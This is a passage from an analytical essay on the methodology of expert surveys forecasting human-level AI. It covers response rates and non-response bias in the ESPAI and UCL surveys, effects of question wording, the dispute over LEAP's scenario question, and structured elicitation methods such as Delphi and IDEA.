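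The ESPAI question removes some of the difficulty because respondents estimate when HLMI will be feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it, and assume no major disruption to science. They therefore don't need to predict how quickly businesses will replace workers or whether a war will stop research. But Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the nontechnical influences on AI, and that experts in other subjects have often forecast poorly. Grace and colleagues still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

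Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. AI Impacts reasonably uses this figure to argue that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, but the figure also means that most of the forecasts came from people with at most a side interest in timelines.

In climate science, agreement on human-caused warming rises with expertise, but in the 2023 ESPAI, neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI. The analysts split the respondents they had this information for into quarters of only 36 to 65 people, so they could have missed a difference of several years. If there really is no difference, the most likely reason is that experience publishing AI research does not help much with forecasting HLMI.

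Where researchers work may affect their answers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more skeptical than researchers at leading AI companies that AI would explosively speed up its own development. Twenty-five people are too few to measure the gap, and the interviews can't show who is right. Staff at AI companies may have better information, or people who believe in this kind of acceleration may prefer to work there.

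Academics are not a neutral comparison group either. Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since optimism is a reason to enter it. Even if every AI researcher answered, this would bias the survey as a forecast of when HLMI will arrive, though not as a measure of what AI researchers think.

### Response rates

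Of the 20,066 addresses that AI Impacts wrote to in 2023, 1,607 did not work, leaving 18,459. From these it received 2,778 replies, or 15%. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but AI Impacts puts the same survey's rate at 4%. The two organizations count different things. UCL's 7.6% covers everyone who started the survey, whereas the 4% covers only the responses that the team analyzed. On a common basis, as shares of all the addresses that each team wrote to, the figures are:

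| | ESPAI 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the results | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

ESPAI's response rate was two to three times UCL's at every stage. Unlike UCL, ESPAI paid its respondents, and it sent more reminders.

Other surveys of AI researchers fall on both sides of these two:

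| Survey | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | 31% |
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 21% |
| Machine learning researchers, 2019 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Authors at leading AI venues, 2024 | 582 | 6% |

The 2019 survey appears in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which bases its forecasts on only 296 of the 524 responses. The 6% figure comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). Müller and Bostrom's overall response rate was 31%, but rates ranged from 10% for the Greek association to 65% for participants in conferences on general intelligence, the group most committed to the subject.

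AI Impacts received 1,580 responses to the 2024 ESPAI, far fewer than the year before. According to its FAQ, the invitations went to "tens of thousands" of people. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate was below 8%.

AI Impacts defends the 2023 ESPAI's 15% response rate by citing an analysis of 199 surveys. The median response rate in that analysis was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. By that comparison, the ESPAI did well for its size, but the people who replied could still differ enough from those who did not to cause a large error.

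### How wrong a low response rate could make the result

Suppose that 15% of the people in a frame reply and half of them hold some view, for example that HLMI is more likely than not by 2050. These people are 7.5% of the frame. The share in the whole frame is then 7.5% if no nonrespondents hold the view, and 92.5% (7.5% plus 85%) if they all do. Without further assumptions, the survey shows only that the true share lies between these two figures.

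In general, if a share *r* of the frame replies and a share *s* of the respondents hold the view, the true share lies between *rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*). The width of this range is 1 − *r*, so it depends only on the response rate:

| Response rate | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 98% |
| 15% | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 40% | 60% |

(All four rows assume that half of the respondents hold the view.)

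With 2,778 randomly chosen respondents, the usual 95% margin of error around 50% is about two percentage points either way. The possible error from non-response is 42.5 points either way, and it would not shrink if AI Impacts invited a million people and 15% of them replied.

The problem is worse for a median year. If fewer than half of the people in a frame reply, as at a response rate of 15%, the replies alone can't limit where the frame's median lies, because the people who didn't reply are a majority. At a response rate of 80%, the frame's median must lie between the respondents' 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles.

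These cases are extreme because they assume that all the researchers who ignored ESPAI share one opinion. A more realistic calculation assumes that people who hold the view are *k* times as likely to reply as people who do not. If *s* is the share of respondents who hold the view, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). When half of the respondents hold the view, the true share is 40% if *k* is 1.5, 33% if *k* is 2 and 25% if *k* is 3. If people who hold the view are instead less likely to reply by the same factors, the true share is 60%, 67% or 75%.

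The main question is therefore how large *k* could plausibly be. One commentator on ESPAI argued that it should not be much above 1.5, because response rates differ between demographic groups by at most roughly that factor, and opinions about AI should affect willingness to respond less directly than demographics do. This seems a sensible first guess, but nobody has measured *k* for timelines. One reason for caution is that in Müller and Bostrom's survey, participants in conferences on general intelligence replied more than twice as often as the most cited authors, although the conference participants may also have known the organizers better.

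### What narrows the range

People are less able to decide whether to reply based on their opinions if the invitation reveals little about the survey. The invitation to the first ESPAI did not mention the survey's content or goals. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* also used neutral invitations, which revealed only that the survey was related to AI. The 2023 ESPAI invitation was more specific, giving the topic as "the future of AI progress".

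Payment can bring in people who have no particular interest in the subject. AI Impacts tested this before its main 2023 survey by offering $50 to one randomly chosen group of 1,003 people and nothing to another of the same size (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered $50 to everyone in the main survey, which took a median of about 16 minutes. But $50 means more to a doctoral student than to an engineer at an AI company, so payment may raise the response rate and still leave the sample unbalanced.

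Researchers can also check for imbalance by looking up people who did not reply. Grace and colleagues gathered public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest difference they found, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

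The 2019 survey had a similar imbalance. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it) than non-respondents and were more likely to work in academia. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper based on the same survey, suggests adding more industry researchers to the sampling frame. ESPAI's frame has the same weakness because it leaves out some people who build advanced AI but do not publish. Those who are included also reply less often.

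Once researchers know which groups are missing, they can reweight the answers, giving more weight to groups that replied too rarely. The effect on the HLMI date is easy to estimate for Asia. Of the 1,609 people in ESPAI's regional comparison, 624 (39%) had done their undergraduate studies there. If such people replied at 84% of the average rate, they make up about 39% / 0.84, or 46%, of the frame. They expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. Raising their weight by seven percentage points therefore moves the average date earlier by about 0.07 × 11 years, which is less than a year. (This is approximate, partly because the paper gives the 84% for people who are in Asia, whereas the difference of 11 years is for people who studied there.)

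Reweighting by gender would probably change even less. Women were about a tenth of the respondents, and if they responded at 66% of the average rate, they would be about 15% of the sampling frame. Even if women expected HLMI ten years earlier or later than men, and there is no sign of this in the survey, the correction would be about half a year.

The correction for industry could be larger. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20% of respondents worked in industry and that people in industry expected HLMI ten years earlier than academics. People in industry are 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so they would make up about 33% of non-respondents and 31% of the whole sampling frame. Reweighting would then make the forecast date about a year earlier. However, Grace and colleagues found that most demographic characteristics had no significant association with the answers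 about HLMI.

Reweighting for the known imbalances would move ESPAI's date by a year or two at most, far less than the spread of individual forecasts. However, reweighting assumes that within each group, the people who replied have the same opinions as those who did not. If the academics and engineers who replied were the most excited about AI in their groups, giving the engineers more weight would not remove the bias. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* states this limit. Its comparison of 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents rules out a large bias from the characteristics that the team measured, but not from anything else.

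### The dispute over ESPAI's sample

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that ESPAI's "top AI venues" did not include the leading conferences on AI and ethics. She had received an invitation and ignored it, as she usually does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people, who get less email, and people who are "keen to have their voices heard".

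She was right that senior people replied less often. AI Impacts responds that this hardly affects the answers about extinction. Of all participants, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, compared with 59% of those with over 1,000 citations and 56% of those with over 10,000. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with at least 20 years in their field. Timeline answers did not differ significantly by citations or time in the field, but that comparison involved few people.

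Mitchell did not reply because she was too busy. If that reason were typical, the missing replies would be harmless to the forecast unless busy people expect different dates from everyone else. She also suspects that people who want to be heard are more likely to reply, which is a more serious problem because it links the decision to reply directly to people's opinions.

Nobody has tested her objection about the venues. The four venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 made little difference to the HLMI date, but they are technical venues like the original two. Researchers who study the social effects of AI might answer differently. Whether to include them depends on whether the survey is meant to represent people who build AI or everyone who studies it.

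Most of the dispute has been about extinction risk. Critics suspect that people who worry about it were more likely to take part, and AI Impacts has answered them at length in its FAQ. Some of its replies also help with timelines:

| Reply | Does it cover timelines? |
|---|---|
| About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left because they disliked the questions | Yes |
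| The invitation did not mention risk | In part, since it did mention the future of AI progress |
| Only 10.3% had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety researchers must be a small minority | Yes, and only 7.6% had thought that much about when HLMI would arrive |
| People who had thought little about those impacts also gave extinction a median of 5% | No |
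| People who studied in Asia replied less often and expected HLMI earlier | Yes, and correcting for this would make the forecast earlier |

The strongest defense of the extinction result is that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as the whole sample. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it. An analyst could run the same check on timelines by comparing the HLMI dates of respondents who had thought a lot about timelines with those of respondents who had not. This would take very little work because AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers.

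The reply about the invitation is much weaker for timelines than for the questions about extinction. A researcher who expects rapid progress may find a survey on "the future of AI progress" more interesting than a colleague who expects little change. The invitation also linked to earlier ESPAI results. AI Impacts argues that the link did not reveal the extinction questions, because the summary of the 2016 paper is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones. But anyone who followed the link therefore learned that the survey was about timelines.

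About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They had some opportunity to look at the questions before deciding, though AI Impacts notes that they could see only the first three pages. Even if all 492 of them had stayed and shared one opinion, they would have made up only 15% of a sample of 3,270, so they matter much less than the thousands who never opened the survey.

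In 2022, AI Impacts sent invitations with different logos, including those of organizations known for their concern about AI risk, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. It notes that this was not a careful experiment, because it was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. In 2024, it asked people who declined the survey for their reasons. Only 12 answered, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. If two in 12 were typical, deliberate avoidance would be fairly common, but 12 people out of tens of thousands are too few to generalize from.

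O'Donovan and colleagues criticize ESPAI's questions, and their criticism would apply even if its sample were perfect. They think the survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Their own sample is no better than ESPAI's, since they paid no respondents, got a lower response rate and accept that people interested in their questions were probably more likely to reply.

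AI Impacts concedes that some non-response bias remains and that it could do more to measure the bias, for example by paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect.

### A smaller sample with more follow-up

Survey statisticians have a standard method for dealing with non-response, called two-phase sampling. Researchers first run an ordinary survey, then draw a random sample of the people who did not reply and try much harder to reach them, with higher pay, personal messages and phone calls. Because this second sample is random, its answers can represent those of all the non-respondents.

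For example, a team could draw 1,000 people at random from ESPAI's frame and offer them $50 each. If 15% reply, the team pays 150 people a total of $7,500. It then picks 300 of the remaining 850 at random, contacts them individually and offers them $300 each. If 60% of them answer, the team pays those 180 people a total of $54,000.

If 50% of the first group and 40% of the second hold some view, the estimate for the whole frame is 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40%, or 41.5%. The ordinary survey alone would have given 50%. The difference between the groups also shows how far people who reply readily differ from those who do not.

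The same worst-case reasoning now applies only to the people who did not respond even in the second phase. They make up 40% of 85%, or 34%, of the frame, so the possible range shrinks from 85 percentage points to 34, from about 28% to 62% in this example. The smaller sample adds a margin of error of about six points either way, compared with two for ESPAI, but this increase is small relative to the reduction in the possible range.

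The rewards would come to $61,500. Paying $50 to all 2,778 respondents in 2023 would have cost $138,900, although AI Impacts mentions about $100,000 for 2,000 people, presumably because some respondents did not collect the money. These figures exclude staff time, and contacting 300 researchers individually would take a lot of it. The comparison also depends on whether 60% of people who had ignored several emails would reply if offered $300 and contacted persistently. If only 30% replied, the rewards would cost less, but the worst-case range would still be about 60 points.

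One critic of ESPAI's cost proposed a simpler design, in which AI Impacts would invite about 4,000 randomly chosen people and offer them $100 each. This design would cost less than the 2023 survey only if fewer than 1,389 people replied, a response rate of about 35%. At that rate, the worst-case range would be 65 points wide. Two-phase sampling does better because it spends most of the money on the people who are hardest to reach.

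A small sample would limit a survey like ESPAI, which splits its respondents among many questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, and each of 39 specific tasks received around 250 estimates. With 330 respondents, a team could ask about HLMI and FAOL but would have to drop most of the other questions. High pay might also draw careless answers from people who only want the money, and those who accepted $50 might reasonably feel cheated if they learned that others received $300.

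AI Impacts could combine the two designs by keeping the large survey and adding a second phase for the timeline questions alone. In 2023 it drew a random sample of 589 non-respondents and looked up where they worked and how often they had been cited. Offering those people more money to answer the HLMI question would have shown directly whether they expected different dates from respondents.

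## How the wording of the question changes the forecast

In the 2023 ESPAI, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast by 69 years, while correcting for the survey's known sampling imbalances would move the HLMI date by a year or two at most. AI Impacts could measure the effect of the wording because it assigned the questions at random, so the people who answered each version should on average hold the same opinions.

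### All tasks and all occupations

Grace and colleagues told respondents that HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They said that full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The machines need not exist yet, as long as people could build them. For both questions, they asked respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an inherent advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

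The combined forecasts for the two milestones have differed greatly in every survey:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50% dates | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

This is surprising because an occupation is either one large task or a collection of smaller ones. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and perhaps earlier, since it requires only that people could build the machines.

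Respondents even expected some single occupations to be automated after HLMI. In 2023, the combined forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers both reached 50% later than the HLMI forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of AI research jobs in 109, even later than the 104 years they gave for all occupations together. Only 97 people from all regions answered the FAOL question that year, so the difference between 104 and 109 could be noise, but the difference between 30 and 109 is too large for that.

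The gap looks larger in years than in probabilities because the 2023 FAOL curve rises slowly. It takes 79 years to go from 10% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year, so a change of five points moves the date by about a decade. But the two groups' probabilities also differ widely. A straight line between the published points gives FAOL a chance of about 15% by 2047, compared with 50% for HLMI.

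### Possible explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, but they point to several differences between the questions.

Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Those asked about FAOL may have allowed for wars or other disasters that would delay automation. Suppose respondents saw HLMI and FAOL as the same event and thought a disruption would prevent it entirely. The missing instruction would then fully explain why FAOL has a 15% chance by 2047 rather than 50% only if they put the chance of such a disruption by then at 70%. Nothing else in the survey suggests that AI researchers are so pessimistic about the next few decades, so the instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

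People asked about FAOL first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. So they had a hard case in mind when they reached FAOL, and could not give it an earlier date without contradicting themselves. People asked about HLMI could answer without thinking of any particularly hard task.

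Two results support this explanation. Respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and the sciences (77), so many may have been thinking of work like their own. Among those asked for a year rather than a probability, forecasts for the last occupation and for FAOL moved earlier by similar amounts between 2022 and 2023, about 32 and 38 years, while the HLMI forecast moved by only 12. The margins of error are wide, but we would expect this pattern if people based their FAOL date on the last occupation. However, the explanation does not account for the late date for surgeons, which respondents gave before they had to think of a last occupation.

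Another possibility is that people understand tasks and jobs differently. They may think of a task as short and self-contained, and of a job as also including deciding what needs doing and dealing with the unexpected. The 2023 forecasts for AI research fit this explanation. Respondents expected AI to be able to run a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference before HLMI, but to be able to do the job of an AI researcher only after it. It is consistent to expect the job later than the paper, since the job involves more than writing one paper. But HLMI by definition includes everything an AI researcher does, so expecting the job after HLMI is a contradiction. This explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for the forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers as well as FAOL, though the earlier questions may have widened the gap.

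AI Impacts could separate the three explanations by asking about either tasks or occupations, with or without the instruction about science, and with or without the questions about particular cases. If it tested all eight combinations with as many respondents as the two questions had in 2023, each version would get about 310 answers.

AI Impacts has also estimated the date indirectly. It asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. It then assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because most respondents said that progress had sped up during their careers, and a single area could reach human level long before AI can do every task.

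Until someone resolves the discrepancy, reports on ESPAI should give both dates, 2047 and 2116, because only the first falls within most researchers' lifetimes. Adamczewski merges the answers to both questions into one curve, but the date it gives depends on how much weight each question gets.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied how people gave their forecasts. It asked half of the respondents fixed-years questions, such as "How likely is it that HLMI will exist in 20 years?" The other half got fixed-probabilities questions, such as "In how many years will there be a 50% chance of HLMI?" The first group answered for 10, 20 and 40 years, and the second for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%.

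The format should make no difference to someone with a settled view. If she thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, she can answer "50%" to the fixed-years question and "20 years" to the fixed-probability question. Both answers describe the same point on her cumulative probability curve.

The format made a large difference. In 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 2057 among people who got fixed-years questions and in 2040 among those who got fixed-probabilities questions. The published date of 2047 comes from mixing the two groups in nearly equal numbers. Whether AI researchers think HLMI is more likely than not by 2050 therefore depends on the question format.

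Other surveys found an effect in the same direction:

| Survey | How much shorter were fixed-probabilities forecasts? |
|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 29% |
| Machine learning researchers, 2019 | 43% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 50% |

The figures for 2016 and 2019 come from regressions on individual forecasts, whereas the 2023 figure compares combined curves, so the differences between them are not evidence that the effect is growing. The 2019 forecasts were 43% shorter. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports that survey, gives the figure as 57%, but its coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale, which means that the forecasts were 57% as long. The researchers ask anyone who cites the result to add that it would not be statistically significant under Holm's correction, a stricter test for studies that look for many effects at once. The 2019 result could be a coincidence by itself, but that is very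 unlikely given the ESPAI results from 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Nobody has established why the effect occurs. One guess is that unsure people choose moderate numbers in either format. A moderate probability for each of three listed years produces a late forecast, while a moderate number of years until a 50% chance produces an early one. It is also unclear which format is more accurate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found no clear guidance in earlier research and averaged the two. Averaging is a reasonable compromise, but the result is no more likely to be right than either format unless the two err in opposite directions.

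The wording of the question matters less for measuring how forecasts change. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so researchers' expectations moved earlier whichever format is used. Because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from one survey to the next, ESPAI is better evidence of how opinion has shifted than of when the forecast event will happen.

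### Definitions of human-level AI

Surveys also differ in the ability they ask about, even when news reports describe them all as forecasts of "human-level AI" or "AGI":

| Survey | Work that AI must be able to do | Whom it must match or beat | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Most human professions | A typical human | Not specified |
| ESPAI, HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Lower than theirs |
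| Machine learning researchers, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task | Not specified |
| LEAP, 2026 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025 | Up to five times that of human labor |

Less demanding milestones should get earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an earlier date than ESPAI's, 2040 against 2061, but they were different people answering several years earlier. The 2019 survey is a better comparison because it drew on authors at the same two conferences as the first ESPAI. Its milestone was easier, but its respondents gave a date of 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 answers combined in the same way. Either researchers had become slightly more cautious or they paid little attention to the details of the definition. The 2019 team also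 asked 49 of the 2016 participants the original, harder question, and their date was 2076. That is later than 2060, as it should be, but the group was small and had already given a later date than average in 2016.

### LEAP's question about AGI

The LEAP question from spring 2026 has the most detailed definition of the four. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and meets the conditions in the table, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible.

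The institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it does. It did not directly ask when such a system would exist. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a probability of 80%. For the year of agreement, if it happens, the experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

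The summary "Experts expect AGI in 2050" omits the 20% chance that the panel will not agree before 2100. It also leaves out how uncertain the year is. Even if the panel does agree, the experts' median answers give only a 50% chance that it will do so between 2039 and 2065.

The short version also turns a forecast about the panel's verdict into a forecast about AI. Panelists might recognize AGI years after it arrives, or never agree that a system meets the definition. An answer of 80% could come from someone who is certain AGI will exist before 2100 but sees a one-in-five chance that the panel won't agree, or from someone who trusts the panel completely and puts the chance of AGI at 80%. Respondents also have to imagine who would be voting, since the institute planned monthly surveys only through 2028, according to a summary of its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

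LEAP's definition of "AGI" does not require the ability to wire a house or operate on a patient, although readers may assume that AGI can do everything people can. In that respect it is an easier milestone than HLMI, yet its forecast date is later than ESPAI's 2047, even before allowing for the 20%. Because the two surveys asked different people at different times about events with different conditions, comparing their dates cannot show which group is more optimistic.

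Even the institute's own summary of the question changes its meaning. A footnote describes AGI as exceeding "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The full definition requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional, a much lower standard, and also includes the limit on cost.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

An earlier LEAP question caused a public dispute. In 2025, the institute gave panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops cures for cancer. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each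 scenario as the best match for what had happened.

The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute first reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote could have much more than a 55% chance of winning if the polls are reliable.

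The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguished three questions that the institute's report had mixed up:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute asked for the share of the panel, but it described the question in a footnote as being about the probability of the panel's choice and presented the results as the probability of rapid progress.

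These questions can have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it does not, she still expects 20% to choose it, because people will disagree about what they have seen. She therefore expects an average share of 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 34%. If an expert with the same view of the panel instead expects an average share of 23%, she gives rapid progress only a 5% chance.

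The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the institute penalizes the square of the error, as titotal reports it does, she should give the average, 34%. If it penalized the size of the error, she should give 20%, because she thinks that is the more likely outcome. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, and titotal suspects that many respondents gave the probability of rapid progress instead. David Mathers, one of the panel's forecasters, acknowledged misreading it.

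The institute corrected its report and announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It also defended asking about the panel's votes, which can be counted. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether "rapid progress" happened, so nobody can objectively score a forecast of it. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking about the panel separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from what she expects her peers to conclude, and that the report's main findings did not depend on this one question.

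Karger is right about the report as a whole, and questions that researchers can score are valuable. But readers cannot tell from a single number both what an expert thinks of AI and what she thinks of the panel. The correction made the published sentence match the question, but readers still cannot tell which question each respondent had answered. titotal proposes asking for the probability of each scenario directly, then adding questions about the panel that the institute can score. The 2026 AGI question is clearer in that respondents give a probability, but their answers still combine their beliefs about AI with their beliefs about the panel.

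Bouchard also criticized the choice of scenarios, arguing that the slowest one already involved considerable progress and may have led people to treat that much as the minimum. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, replied that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that the answers did not suggest a large bias. A member of the LEAP team noted that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Bouchard answered that one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters. The HLMI answers also looked reasonable until AI Impacts compared them with the answers about occupations. Bouchard's point is a good reason to test another set of scenarios, but it does not show that the slow scenario biased the answers.

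### Percentages and "1 in X" odds

The largest known effect of wording in this field is on estimates of extinction risk, not timelines. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published a test in which college-educated members of the public estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Bouchard reports that the median was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

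The test changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it does not show which change mattered. People may have had trouble expressing tiny probabilities as percentages, or the examples may have led them to give much smaller numbers than they otherwise would have.

AI Impacts doubts that the result undermines its own survey, in which the median researcher also gave extinction a chance of about 5%. Someone who means 0.0001% but wants to enter a whole number would more naturally choose 0% or 1% than 5%. AI Impacts also knows of no other study with the same finding. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher risks than those who had not. These are good reasons not to replace the 5% with 1 in 15 million, but they don't show that 5% is accurate.

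The choice between percentages and "1 in X" ratios probably matters most when the probability is very low, as it might be for HLMI within a year. Median dates should depend less on the format because "50%" and "1 in 2" are equally familiar. ESPAI has not tested this, and its respondents' answers have differed from its designers' expectations before.

### What tests of wording can detect

One way researchers find problems with wording is to randomly assign respondents different versions of a question. This shows whether the versions get different answers and how large the difference is, but not which version is better. It can also only compare versions that someone has thought of. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing different wordings within its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

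Coherence checks find answers that contradict each other. In the 2023 ESPAI, 206 people, about 7% of those who answered questions about milestones, gave at least one forecast in which the probability fell over time. Some may have thought the question asked for the chance of arrival within each period rather than by each date. Grace and colleagues removed 555 such answers, but this check would not catch someone who misunderstood the question and still gave probabilities that rose.

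In a think-aloud pretest, people take a draft of the survey while explaining what they think each question means and how they reach their answers. AI Impacts tests its questions this way. A few such interviews could have revealed that people were confusing vote shares with probabilities in LEAP's scenario question, which the answers alone would not reveal because they look the same either way. But pretests usually involve few people, and each may find a question clear while understanding it differently from the others.

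Better wording can correct misunderstandings, but some respondents may have no settled opinion to report. Few ESPAI respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, and many of the others probably worked out a date only when they saw the question. For them, 2040 and 2057 may both be honest answers.

Each ESPAI respondent sees only the HLMI or the FAOL question, so they have no chance to notice that their answers to the two would conflict. AI Impacts could ask a few hundred randomly chosen respondents both questions, point out any contradiction and let them revise their answers. This would show how many regard the gap between their dates as a mistake, and which date they would change.

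## Structured procedures in which experts discuss and revise their estimates

When experts answer a questionnaire once and alone, their mistakes stay in the results and they don't hear what the other experts know. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish an observer would count on one reef in a two-minute survey. One participant answered 60, then corrected this to 0.6 during a group discussion. Another realized that the reef was nearer to a different town and lowered the estimate. A third told the group that the previous year's count was 0.05. The actual count turned out to be 0.14.

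Surveys of AI experts contain similar mistakes. At least one LEAP forecaster misread the question about scenarios, and some ESPAI respondents gave probabilities that fell over time. Surveying more people does not correct a misreading that many respondents share, or help a roboticist learn what an economist knows about the price of computing.

Structured expert elicitation, a documented procedure for obtaining and combining probabilities from experts, is meant to reduce these problems. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* (Hanea, Hilton and colleagues, 2022) lists five conditions for a structured procedure: it asks about things that could in principle be measured, follows rules that others can review and repeat, takes steps against known biases, documents everything, and lets researchers check the answers against reality. A study of AI timelines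 can meet the first four conditions now, but can fully meet the last only after the forecast dates have passed.

### Delphi, the Sheffield framework and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes its usual form. Experts read the same briefing and separately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of where the experts agree, where they disagree and why some gave unusual answers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers converge. Because the reasons are anonymous, a doctoral student's argument can count for as much as a famous professor's. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

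In the Sheffield framework, developed by statisticians at the University of Sheffield, a small group of experts meets with a facilitator. They review a shared summary of the evidence, and each privately writes down a plausible range, a median and other quantiles. The facilitator shows everyone the resulting curves and asks the experts to explain the differences. The group then has to agree on one distribution that describes what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing all the estimates and hearing the discussion, though members can keep their own opinions. The facilitator fits a curve to the group's answer and points out what it implies, for example a 20% chance that the event happens after 2080, so that the group can adjust it.

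IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate" and is a modified form of Delphi. Experts first investigate a question and answer it privately. They see each other's anonymous answers, discuss them with a facilitator's help and then give a second private estimate. An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

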